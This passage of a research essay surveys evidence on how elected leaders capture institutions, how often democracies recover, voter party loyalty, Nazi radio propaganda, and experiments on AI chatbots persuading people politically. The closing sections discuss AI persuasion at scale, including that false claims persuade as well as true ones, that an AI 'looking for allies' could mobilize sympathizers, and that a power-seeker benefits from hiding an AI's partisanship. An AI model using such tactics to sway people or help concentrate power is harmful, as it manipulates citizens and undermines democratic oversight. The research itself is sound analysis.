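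Even the 23 percent survival rate probably understates how often attempts at capture fail. If opponents stop an attempt before the index falls by 0.10, it never enters the data. Suppose 100 leaders try to capture their courts, opponents stop half of them before the index has fallen that far, and 40 of the remaining 50 succeed. The dataset would contain 50 episodes and show a survival rate of 20 percent, although 60 of the 100 attempts had failed. Kaufman (2025) similarly criticizes studies that count only outright collapses, because they omit a much larger number of declines that stop short of collapse.

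### Sudden seizures by leaders in office

Self-coups are easier to count because each has a date, but researchers still disagree about which events qualify. Goldsmith merged eight international datasets into a list of 147 and found large discrepancies among the datasets. In Asia Times in December 2024, the political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright counted 46 attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, more than four in five of them successful. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, used a narrower definition that covers only leaders who stay beyond their legal term by unconstitutional means. Of 83 such attempts between 1945 and 2023, 64 (77 percent) succeeded.

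Ordinary coups succeed much less often. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 that succeeded and 408 that failed between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54 percent. Singh's account, in which officers back the side they think will win, helps to explain the difference. Plotters have to persuade officers that the government is about to fall, whereas a president already gives the orders, and officers expect each other to obey them.

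The 80 percent success rate covers presidents who chose to try when they thought the moment was right, including a few, such as Castillo and Yoon, who badly misjudged it. Most leaders who expect to fail never try, so a randomly chosen president would not necessarily have an 80 percent chance. Those who try and fail usually lose office. Chin and Wright found only one leader who stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, and he had to agree to early elections in which he would not run.

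Leaders mostly targeted the institutions that could remove or restrain them. More than half of the attempts were aimed at the courts or the legislature, and about 40 percent at an election or its winner. Only a quarter involved a declaration of emergency.

### How long a decline lasts

Walz sorted 94 episodes since 1900 by length. The decline took five years or less in 69 and longer in 25. He tried every cutoff from one year to ten and chose five because it best separated steep declines from gentle ones. No cutoff separated them well, though, because the speed of decline still varied a lot within each group.

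Five years is also about the longest that most elected governments can go without facing voters, and Walz suggests that this is why the split falls at five years. A leader can change the rules abruptly, so that no fair election comes in time to remove him, or slowly enough that voters and opponents do not notice the danger. If he goes slowly, he has to win at least one more election before he finishes.

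Only leaders who stay in office for years can capture institutions slowly, and populists tend to last longer. According to the Tony Blair Institute, 80 percent of populist governments are still in office after three years, compared with about half of non-populist ones. After ten years, more than a quarter of populist governments are still in office, compared with 6 percent of non-populist ones.

Conversion time starts when a leader takes office, while an episode starts when the country's democracy score first falls. Turkey still had a Polity score of 9 in 2013, ten years into Erdoğan's rule, and then fell to −4 within five years. An episode measured from that fall would leave out the first decade. The end points can differ too, because conversion ends when voters lose their last real chance to remove the leader, and the score may stop falling before or after that.

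### Why recent declines look slower

In the debate that Aydın-Düzgit and colleagues published, Lührmann and Lindberg report that declines have become slower and shallower since 1994, with the median fall in the index less than half what it was before. They think rulers now face worse consequences for sudden moves. Elections that were obviously stolen set off mass protests in several countries in the early 2000s. When President Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia refused to accept defeat in 2016, neighboring countries sent troops and drove him into exile.

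Part of the slowdown comes from a change in who brings democracies down. Coups and civil wars caused nearly three quarters of democratic collapses between 1960 and 1990, as the Tony Blair Institute notes, and elected leaders have caused just over half since the Cold War. A general can close a parliament in a night, but an elected leader usually has to pass laws and wait for judges to retire. The average pace could therefore fall even if elected leaders were moving as fast as ever.

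Several facts suggest that slow declines have added to fast ones rather than replaced them. According to Walz, more than half of the fast declines that ended in a change of regime have happened since 1989. A third of all self-coup attempts by elected leaders came in the decade before 2024, and Chin and Wright suspect that foreign governments have become less willing to punish such attempts. Both points are hard to reconcile with the view that sudden moves now carry heavier penalties.

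Tsveta Petrova, another contributor to the Aydın-Düzgit and colleagues debate, objected that Poland's decline was neither slow nor hidden. Law and Justice did in two years what had taken Fidesz close to six. Petrova argues that the Polish party was faster because it could copy a method Orbán had to invent. If that is right, capturing institutions by legal means should get faster as more leaders learn how others did it. Poland's opposition also stayed livelier than Hungary's, which fits the theory that a ruler who moves fast alerts his targets.

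The United States is the most recent fast case. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls the concentration of power in President Trump's second term the most rapid executive aggrandizement in modern history. Its measure of the legislature's constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a hundred years, while its scores for elections barely changed.

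### Pairwise domination analysis

Sato and colleagues looked for a typical order of capture using *pairwise domination analysis*, a method from evolutionary biology. They compared indicators two at a time to see which one stayed higher for most of a decline, and treated that one as falling later.

Suppose experts score a declining country from 0 (worst) to 4 (best) on three indicators.

| Year | Parliament's oversight of the executive | Press freedom | Fair elections |
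|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Years 2 and 3 are identical, so the method merges them, which leaves five distinct states. One indicator dominates another if it is higher in more than half of the states. Press freedom is higher than oversight in three of the five, so it dominates oversight. Fair elections are higher than oversight in four states and higher than press freedom in three, so they dominate both.

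Each indicator's score is the number of indicators that dominate it minus the number it dominates. Oversight scores 2, press freedom 0 and fair elections −2. A higher score means an earlier decline, so oversight declines first, then press freedom, then fair elections.

Merging identical years keeps long periods without change from outweighing the changes. If year 3 had stayed in, elections would have been higher than press freedom in only three of six states, which is not more than half, so the method could not have put the two in order. But because of the merging, the method gives the same answer whether the steps were a year or a decade apart.

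The method also compares the indicators' levels, not the dates on which they fell. If oversight had started at 1 and never moved while elections slid from 4 to 2, elections would still be higher in every state, and oversight would appear to have fallen early. Sato and colleagues assume that a score of 3 means the same thing on every indicator, and some of their ranking may reflect institutions that were weak to begin with.

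### Parliaments and courts first, elections last

Sato and colleagues applied the method to 69 completed episodes in democracies between 1900 and 2021. They used 31 indicators, of which 7 measure horizontal accountability (checks by legislatures, courts and other state bodies), 13 measure diagonal accountability (the media and civil society) and 11 measure vertical accountability (elections and parties). Horizontal accountability tended to fall first, then diagonal, then vertical. The order was the same when they required an indicator to be higher in two thirds of the states instead of half.

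They had expected the media and civil society to fall first. In the political scientist Juan Linz's classic 1978 account, democratic decline starts with extremist movements in the streets, and the government responds by restricting protest and the press. Before 1994, the indicators for the media and civil society did fall earlier in a decline than they have since. More recent leaders who want to escape control have mostly won office themselves, so they can target the legislature and the courts first and deal with hostile newspapers later.

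In countries with long experience of democracy, leaders tend to capture the media, universities and civil society groups earlier than elsewhere, and the courts and election authorities later. Sato and colleagues think leaders there begin with the easier targets because the formal institutions are too strong to attack at once.

Censorship is nevertheless the most common tactic today. Nord and colleagues found it in 32 of the 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, many of which were already autocracies. The count doesn't show which tactic each government used first, so most of them could have started with a different one.

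Because elections fall last, they often keep working for some time after the judges and legislators who would protect them have lost their independence. This helps explain why leaders such as Orbán could still lose. The ranking does not show how long that period lasts, because the method removes time from the data.

### Warning signs of breakdown

The order was nearly the same whether or not democracy survived. Sato and colleagues plotted the scores from episodes that ended in breakdown against the scores from those that did not, and one set explained 79 percent of the variation in the other.

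Three indicators fell relatively early where democracy broke down: oversight of the executive, the legislature's ability to investigate the executive, and the independence of the body that runs elections. Where democracy survived, the overall fairness of elections and critical coverage in the media fell relatively early. Sato and colleagues suggest that the first three indicators could serve as warning signs, but they also consider the possibility that outside factors matter more than the order in which indicators fall.

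It is a reasonable guess that the early loss of investigations and the election body warns of breakdown, since a leader who has disabled both would be hard to stop. But only 7 of the 69 democracies survived, so coding two or three of them differently could change the result. And because 90 percent of all the episodes ended in breakdown, it adds little to say that episodes with these early losses typically did. The 2025 revision, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues), covers 63 episodes up to 2022. It confirms the general order, its similarity across outcomes and the later fall of the media and civil society in recent decades. Its three main findings do not include the warning signs.

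### Fast captures and the missing police

Yearly scores work worst for the fastest cases. A yearly dataset shows everything Hitler's government captured in its first six months as a single change between 1932 and 1933, without showing the order. Castillo's and Yoon's attempts were over within hours, so they can hardly affect a yearly average. The Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* describes a newer database that may help. It uses newspaper text to identify coups, evasions of term limits and attacks on judges in more than 170 countries, and can be updated far more often than once a year.

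A larger gap is that none of the 31 indicators measures whether the police and army would obey an unlawful order. Yet Chin and Wright found that most failed self-coups fail because military and party elites defect. GIGA's (2025) analysis of Yoon's attempt lists his earlier politicization of the security forces among the conditions that contributed to it. Coup records are a poor substitute because they include soldiers' moves against a ruler but omit quiet refusals to act for one.

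The finding that legislatures and courts are captured first means that they are captured before the media and elections. The ranking doesn't cover the police or the army, so it can't show whether leaders secure either of them before any of these. It would miss, for example, that Göring took charge of the Prussian police about four weeks before judges lost the power to free political prisoners.

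## Cross-country data on whether captured institutions are won back

By V-Dem's count, a little over half of the democracies that broke down in the last 30 years became democracies again within a few years. This suggests that a ruler who captures institutions can still be removed. But Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, working from the same data, found that only about one in ten recent recoveries lasted five years.

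### How V-Dem identifies a U-turn

A *U-turn* is a period of autocratization soon followed by a recovery linked to it. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) identify U-turns with V-Dem's index of electoral democracy. The index must fall by at least 0.10 and then rise by at least 0.10, with the rise starting within five years of the end of the fall. They chose five years because most countries hold an election in that time, though they admit that the number is arbitrary. They infer the link between the decline and the recovery from timing, since they could not show for every case that one was a reaction to the other. They count a country's earlier level of democracy as restored if it ends up within 0.10 of where it started.

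Argentina returned to democracy twice after 1966, but V-Dem counts only the first return as a U-turn. Soldiers took power in 1966, and the index fell from 0.52 to 0.10. Elections in 1973 helped to bring it up to 0.57 by 1974. The army took over again in 1976 and ruled until 1983. The recovery from this second dictatorship does not count as a U-turn because six years passed between the end of the decline and the start of the recovery. So the data include quick recoveries that soon collapsed and leave out slower ones. A country without a U-turn may still have got rid of its ruler eventually, as Chile did with Augusto Pinochet and the Philippines did with Ferdinand Marcos.

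### How often declines turn around

The version of *When autocratization is reversed* published in 2025 counts 102 U-turns, or reversals of autocratization, between 1900 and 2023. They make up 52 percent of all episodes of autocratization and 73 percent of those in the last 30 years. Nine in ten U-turns restored or improved on the country's earlier level of democracy.

But these figures include autocracies that became harsher and then relaxed. Bianchi and colleagues point out that 36 of the 68 recoveries that returned a country to roughly its earlier level of democracy began and ended below the threshold for democracy. By V-Dem's rules, Thailand was in the middle of a U-turn in 2025, even though its Constitutional Court had dissolved the party that won the last election and removed two prime ministers in two years.

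A January 2025 policy brief from V-Dem gives separate figures for declines that began in democracies.

| Period | All declines | Declines that began in democracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2023 | 52% became U-turns | 46% became U-turns after democracy broke down |
| Last 30 years | 73% became U-turns | 42% became U-turns after democracy broke down, or 54% of all breakdowns |

The 73 percent is probably too high to use as a forecast. In the 2024 working paper, the equivalent figure was 70 percent, or 32 of the 46 recent episodes that had finished, but another 40 were ongoing. V-Dem treats a decline as finished as soon as the index rises by 0.03 in a year, but only after five years if the country stays at the bottom. Quick recoveries therefore enter the statistics sooner than lasting autocracies. If none of the 40 had turned around, the share would have dropped to 37 percent. Nord, Angiolillo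 and colleagues thought about 28 of them might turn around if the trend continued.

In slides from November 2025, Nord reports that 35 percent of declines in the last 30 years ended in lasting autocracy.

### Ten years as an apparent deadline

In an average U-turn, the decline lasts 2.9 years, the country stays near the bottom for 2.4 years, and the recovery takes another 3.7 years. The time near the bottom and the recovery together last about twice as long as the decline.

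Timing seems to matter a lot. According to V-Dem's brief, countries that recovered stopped the decline after about four years on average and began to reverse it after about six, roughly one electoral term. No democracy that broke down has returned to its earlier level after declining for more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia.

Weak rulers tend to lose early, so those still in power after ten years would be hard to remove even if the passing of time had made no difference. Their survival therefore doesn't show that capture becomes permanent after a decade. Hungary will be a good test of whether institutions can be won back after that long, since Orbán lost after sixteen years, but V-Dem has not yet published scores for 2026. Autocracies also don't seem to be inherently longer-lived than democracies. *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* (Chong and Gradstein, 2026) covers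 202 countries between 1900 and 2024 and finds that most of autocracy's apparent advantage in durability disappears after accounting for the historical mix of cases.

### Many losing rulers had not finished capturing institutions

The recovery rates are for democracies that broke down, not only those whose rulers controlled the courts, the election body and the army. Many of these rulers lost because at least one institution remained outside their control. V-Dem's brief lists continued judicial independence as a key factor behind U-turns, and reports that the integrity of elections, including an independent election body, played a role in almost half of the U-turns between 2000 and 2023.

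Of the ten U-turns under way in 2025, five (Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland) began while the country was still a democracy, according to Nord and colleagues' *Democracy Report 2026*. So if 54 percent of broken-down democracies recover, the rate is probably a good deal lower for countries where a ruler has gained full control of the courts, police, army and media. The index cannot be used to calculate that rate because it does not measure the loyalty of soldiers and police.

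### The case against democratic resilience

Bianchi and colleagues checked whether countries that had returned to democracy through a U-turn kept their new level for five years, meaning that their score on the index fell by no more than 0.05. About four in five of the recoveries before 1994 lasted by this measure, compared with about one in ten of those since. The only recoveries that lasted in the later period were in Mali and Malawi, and both countries had stopped being democracies by the sixth year.

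The exact shares are uncertain because the case counts in the accepted manuscript do not match its percentages. In the abstract of the published version, Bianchi and colleagues give no percentage but write that almost all recoveries since 1994 failed to last. The data also end in 2022, the year five of the later recoveries finished, so it was too early to judge whether those five would last. A recovery that finished in 2019 could already have failed by 2022, but not enough time had passed for it to count as lasting.

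Some of the contrast with earlier decades arises because countries were then recovering from different things. In 1944, thirteen countries were in the middle of a U-turn, many of them in Europe under German occupation. After the war, the Danes and the Dutch could bring back institutions that a foreign army had suspended. Poland's government has to take its institutions back from people appointed by an earlier elected government, and in 2025 a narrow majority of voters chose a president supported by the earlier government's party. Bianchi and colleagues warn against treating such different recoveries as alike. Recoveries from coups did not always last in the earlier period either. Argentina had three U-turns between 1950 and 1974.

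The five-year test is strict as well. If a country falls from 0.70 to 0.45, climbs back to 0.68 and then slips to 0.62, V-Dem counts a U-turn that restored democracy, while Bianchi and colleagues count a failed recovery. Both are correct under their own rules, and voters in that country can probably still remove their government. Even so, a failure rate near nine in ten is far worse than normal. More than half of all democracies have had no substantial decline since 1994, according to V-Dem's brief.

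### Why repairs fail

One reason is that the old ruler's appointees stay in their posts. Mahinda Rajapaksa weakened the courts and repressed journalists during his ten years governing Sri Lanka. In 2015 he lost the presidency to Maithripala Sirisena, who promised to limit the office's powers. Rajapaksa's loyalists still filled many of the institutions that Sirisena wanted to reform, and they could obstruct him. In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro increased the number of military personnel in senior government roles by 438. Cheeseman told NPR, in *After backsliding, democracy often comes back weaker and more fragile*, that loyalists in courts, bureaucracies and parties can keep blocking accountability after the leader has gone.

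Repressive laws also tend to stay in force after the governments that passed them lose power. Between 1990 and 2024, 130 countries adopted laws or policies restricting nongovernmental organizations. A new government that wants to repeal such laws may need approval from a president or court allied with the old ruler, as Tusk's government does in Poland.

The new government may not want to repeal them anyway. Hakainde Hichilema won Zambia's presidency in 2021, after the previous president had jailed him on false treason charges. His government first decriminalized criticism of the president, but later prevented opposition parties from organizing and introduced intrusive cybercrime laws. In Sri Lanka, Sirisena tried to replace his prime minister with Rajapaksa in 2018, and Rajapaksa's brother Gotabaya won the presidency the next year. Peru's Congress removed Castillo within hours of his attempted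 self-coup, but later brought the Constitutional Court and the ombudsman's office under its influence.

Bianchi and colleagues add that help from abroad has shrunk. Western governments have cut their funding for democracy and often keep quiet about rigged elections for fear of pushing a country toward China or Russia.

These explanations are plausible, but they rest mainly on case histories. Almost no recent recovery passed the test, so there are hardly any successes to compare with the failures, and it is hard to tell which cause matters most. The causes also benefit different people, because the old ruler's control partly survives the loss of office when loyalists block repairs, but passes to the successor when the successor keeps the inherited powers.

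### V-Dem's response and a separate count

V-Dem's closest response is *Democracy Report 2026*, in which Nord and colleagues cite the critics' paper and use Zambia to show how fragile U-turns can be. Zambia had become a democracy again by 2022 but slipped back into autocracy in 2025. V-Dem still classes Zambia as a U-turn because its rules record a new breakdown only after an autocratic election. Recoveries have also ended in Ecuador, where democracy is declining again, and in Tunisia, where most parties had boycotted the elections that produced the apparent improvement. Of the 44 countries becoming more autocratic in 2025, 20 had recently been growing more democratic.

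In *Alarm or Caution*, Somer and McCoy (2026) independently reached a similarly bleak result. They found 25 countries that had become less democratic under elected governments since 1990. Only four had returned to their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka had kept it for more than five years. Six had begun to recover and then declined again, another six had only just begun to recover, and nine were still declining. Hungary was among the nine, but voters removed Orbán four days after the paper came out.

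The sources often disagree about the same country. Somer and McCoy count Poland as fully recovered, but V-Dem still scored it below its 2015 level in 2025. They say Bolivia's recovery stalled, while V-Dem lists it among the democracies that bounced back. Sri Lanka is Somer and McCoy's only lasting success, but Bianchi and colleagues use it as one of their main examples of failure. Protesters drove Gotabaya Rajapaksa out in 2022, and by 2025 Sri Lanka had its highest democracy score ever, so a country can recover even after an earlier attempt has failed.

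### Three meanings of "reversed"

Much of the dispute is over what counts as reversing a capture. It can mean that the ruler is gone, that the institutions are independent again, or that they stay independent under later governments. Cheeseman draws part of this distinction in a piece for the European Democracy Hub by separating electoral U-turns from re-democratization.

| Case | Ruler gone | Institutions repaired | Repair lasted |
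|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, from 2015 | Yes | Partly | No, the old president's brother won in 2019 |
| Ecuador, from 2017 | Yes | Scores rose until 2022 | Doubtful, scores are falling again |
| Zambia, from 2021 | Yes | Democracy returned by 2022 | No, an autocracy again in 2025 |
| Poland, from 2023 | Yes | Partly | Too early to tell |
| Hungary, from 2026 | Yes | Partly | Too early to tell |

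V-Dem's U-turn data mostly measure whether democracy scores recover, while Bianchi and colleagues measure whether the recovery lasts. If both sets of figures applied to the same 100 democracies that had broken down, 54 would recover and five or six would hold their new level for five years. Many elected leaders who capture institutions do lose power, so the claim that capture makes a ruler irremovable is too strong for elected leaders in general. The evidence gives much better support to the weaker claim that capture does damage that outlasts the ruler.

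### Rulers unlike any in the data

All these figures describe human rulers. Even those who control every institution eventually die or grow too old to rule, which gives others a chance to compete for power. President Michael Sata of Zambia, for example, began restricting free speech and assembly after taking office in 2011 and died three years later. His party only narrowly won the election to replace him. A ruler who never aged would not leave such a vacancy, and V-Dem has no records of one, so we can't estimate from its data how long that rule would last.

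Human rulers also need many helpers, and most U-turns depended on some of them refusing to cooperate. Judges ruled against the government, election officials counted votes honestly, or party colleagues changed sides. The rulers in the data had helpers of varying loyalty, but all needed thousands of them. A ruler with the robot soldiers that Arendt imagined would need far fewer, so these recovery rates would be a poor guide to the chances of removing that ruler.

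Finally, every country in the data existed alongside others that its ruler did not control. Allied armies freed Denmark and the Netherlands. Foreign pressure and money contributed to many later recoveries, but according to V-Dem's brief, they work only alongside strong support at home. No ruler since 1900 has held every major state at once, so there is no recovery rate for that situation.

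## Experiments on persuaded supporters and on controlled media

Most American voters will stick with their own party's candidate even if the candidate attacks the checks on power. If voters elsewhere are similar, a popular leader can pack a court without losing the popularity that lets him do it. National records are a poor guide to this because a president who packs a court usually changes taxes and benefits in the same year, and nobody can tell which of these his supporters are reacting to. An experiment can vary only the attack on the court, though participants risk almost nothing by their choices.

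### Party before democracy

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between invented candidates. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate's party and policies, and whether the candidate also held a position that violated a democratic principle, such as press freedom or the rule of law. Candidates with and without such a position were therefore otherwise alike on average.

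Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7 percent of their vote share. The loss fell to 3.5 percent in match-ups that combined parties and policies the way real American elections do. Only about 13.1 percent of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate over such a position if that meant voting for the other party. Republicans and Democrats both punished the other party's candidates more readily than their own, and the bias was about equally strong in each party.

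Ignorance doesn't explain this, since the vast majority of respondents could tell undemocratic practices from democratic ones. Graham and Svolik explain it with a model in which voters weigh democracy against policy. With a single policy issue, a voter scores a candidate as −*α*(*x* − *y*)² − *δM*. Here *x* is the policy the voter wants and *y* is the policy the candidate offers. The weights *α* and *δ* measure how much the voter cares about policy and about democracy. *M* is 1 if the candidate's position is undemocratic and 0 if not.

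Suppose policy runs from 0 to 10, *α* is 1 and *δ* is 2. Candidates at 4 and 6 divide the voters at 5. If the candidate at 6 takes an undemocratic position, the dividing line moves to 5.5, and he loses everyone between 5 and 5.5. If the candidates stand at 2 and 8 instead, the same position moves the line only to about 5.17, because the other candidate's policies are now much worse for most voters, who care as much about democracy as before. He loses even fewer votes if the electorate is polarized too, because few people are in the middle. In Van Lit's comparison of countries, lower polarization was likewise the factor that consistently reduced the odds of a decline beginning.

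A defection rate of 13 percent would still decide a close race, because a leader whose party has 50 percent of the vote would drop to about 43 percent and lose. But if Bukele had lost the same share of his voters in 2024, he would have won with about 74 percent instead of 85. Voters are therefore a useful check on leaders who barely won but a poor one on very popular leaders, who are also the most likely to have the legislative majority needed to capture a court.

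Respondents were hardest on positions that undermined the free press and the rule of law, and most lenient about executive aggrandizement, the method Orbán used, and restrictions on freedom of assembly. They punished extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes more severely than violations of democratic principles. That fits how Orbán finally lost support, since Magyar left Fidesz after a scandal over a pardon and not over the packing of the court, though this is only one case.

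Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, Montana's 2017 special election for the US House of Representatives. On the eve of the election, one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many Montanans had already voted by mail, so only those who voted on election day could react to the assault. Graham and Svolik compared the two groups precinct by precinct and found that voters in moderate precincts punished the candidate by voting across party lines, but voters in heavily partisan precincts stayed loyal to their party.

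In Yale University's press release, *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), Svolik said that if so few voters in one of the oldest democracies punish politicians they favor for undemocratic behavior, nobody should be surprised that voters in Turkey, Hungary or Venezuela failed to stop theirs. This is plausible, but the experiment tested only Americans, and only their first reaction to a single position. Polish voters removed their government after eight years of undemocratic acts, and Hungarian voters removed theirs after sixteen.

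### German radio changes hands

Supporters also judge a leader by what they hear about him. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, studied a radio network that carried opposite political messages within a few years. German radio avoided politics until 1929. The Weimar governments then began to broadcast political news that favored them, and they kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. After 30 January 1933 the Nazis decided who could speak. Hitler, who had never had access to radio before, spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election. The only other party that got airtime was his coalition partner.

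The radio was easy for him to take over because the government had centralized the regional broadcasting companies and put them under the interior ministry in the second half of 1932. Papen was chancellor for most of that time, and he had made the Prussian police easy to take over in much the same way.

Districts near a transmitter differed from remote ones in many ways, so directly comparing their votes would mislead. Adena and colleagues therefore calculated the signal strength in more than 900 districts from the terrain and each transmitter's position and power. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed between elections in districts with strong and weak signals. They adjusted for population, distance to the nearest large city, social makeup and votes in 1924, before the general public had radio.

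In September 1930 the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could hear the government's broadcasts. The party won 18.2 percent, and would have won an estimated 22.3 percent without radio. In March 1933 radio had the opposite effect. The Nazis won 43.9 percent, and would have won an estimated 41.0 percent without it.

Two checks support this reading. Signal strength was unrelated to the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical. The effect also still changed sign when the researchers used the same year's signal strength for both elections, so new transmitters cannot explain it. The evidence is somewhat weaker than Wang's on Father Coughlin, because most of Germany is too flat for hills alone to create enough variation in reception. The Nazi government was also arresting opponents in early 1933, possibly more in some places than in others. Still, it is hard to think of a fixed difference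 between districts that would have hurt the Nazis in 1930 and helped them in 1933.

Radio added 2.9 points to the Nazi vote in March 1933, about a quarter of the party's gain since November. Those points may also have given Hitler's coalition its majority, since without them, and with his partners' vote unchanged, it would have had about 49 percent. But the majority mattered less because it was too small to pass the Enabling Act.

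The Nazis' first radio campaign was rather inefficient. Assuming four voters per radio subscription, Adena and colleagues estimate that it persuaded 9.8 percent of the people it reached who were not already persuaded, while the Weimar government's message against extremist parties persuaded 36.8 percent in 1930. The Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. It is also easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it, because they can just stay at home.

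Radio had a larger effect on party membership. Signal strength had no clear relation to new Nazi membership in 1932 but a strong one between February and May 1933. Adena and colleagues attribute 58 percent of the new members in the first months of Nazi control to the broadcasts. Some of these people probably joined because the radio convinced them that the Nazis had won and that membership would help their careers. Their motives may hardly matter for turning influence into control, because an official who joins out of ambition can carry out orders as well as a believer, at least while the party looks secure.

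Later radio propaganda worked in some towns and backfired in others. In the second half of the 1930s, towns with stronger reception had more deportations of Jews, which at that time mostly followed denunciations by neighbors, and sent more antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. These effects were largest in towns where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. In towns that had a Jewish community then but no such attacks, stronger reception reduced both deportations and letters. So a ruler who captures the radio can strengthen beliefs that people already hold, but may put off those who find the message repugnant.

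### How far a conversation with an AI moves opinion

Unlike a radio broadcast, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model by text for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The ratings of people who talked with the leading models of spring 2025 moved roughly 9 to 12 points more than those of a control group. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

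The models were most persuasive when they gave many facts or claims that looked like facts. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Telling the models to give information increased persuasion more than telling them to use stories or appeal to the person's moral values, but it also made some models less accurate. For one GPT-4o version, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

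Persuasion on this scale does not require a leading company's best model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose among the replies of a small, openly available model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) summarizes experiments that Lin and colleagues ran during three national elections. In the experiment with more than 2,300 Americans, two months before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward him. The larger effect was about four times that of the campaign advertisements that researchers had tested in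 2016 and 2020. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

David Rand, who worked on the study, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect." Americans had probably settled their views of Trump long before the study, and Graham and Svolik's results suggest that party loyalty also keeps many of them from switching sides. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could differ.

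### Debaters and canvassers against AI

A movement already has human persuaders, so an AI adds something only if it beats them or costs less. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy with either an AI or a paid human persuader, without knowing which. Some of the persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. Others were canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

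| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual human was more persuasive than the AI's average once the analysis allowed for chance. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

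Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers slowed it from its normal 294 words, sent almost at once, to the debaters' pace of about 55 words every minute and a half. So its advantage seems to come from the number of claims it can make, about 37 per conversation at full speed. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

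The persuaders and their audience were strangers who communicated by text, so the experiments do not show that an AI could out-argue a colonel when the listener is a sergeant who has served under that colonel for years.

### How long the change lasts

Most of the effect fades within months. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. In their comparison with human experts, they questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. These studies used different models and participants, but they suggest that more than half of the effect disappears in the first month and most of the rest within a year.

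On this evidence, Machiavelli was right that people do not stay persuaded, at least after a single conversation. Anyone who won support that way would have only months to turn it into something more durable. Coughlin's influence was still visible in the vote four years after he went off the air, but his listeners had heard him week after week.

An AI could also talk to the same people every week, and hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots that often. The most important question these studies leave open is whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. If they do, a persuader with lasting access to people would have much less reason to hurry, and control of the channel would matter more than the strength of any one argument.

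Suspicion of the persuader's motives could limit an AI's influence. In the experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. An AI known to work for the ruling party may therefore be less persuasive than one that seems neutral. This gives anyone using an AI to gain power a reason to hide whose side it is on.

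### From opinions to actions

People who change their minds do not necessarily act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk with an AI that tried to persuade them to support one of eight real petitions. To count as having signed, participants had to open a separate website and enter their name and email address. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and by 19.7 in the second.

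Versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. This comparison covers only 15 versions in one study and eight in the other, so it could have missed a moderate relationship between persuading people and getting them to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI looking for allies might therefore do better by finding sympathizers and giving them something to do than by winning over opponents.

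Donations followed a similar pattern. In the last experiment of the comparison with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

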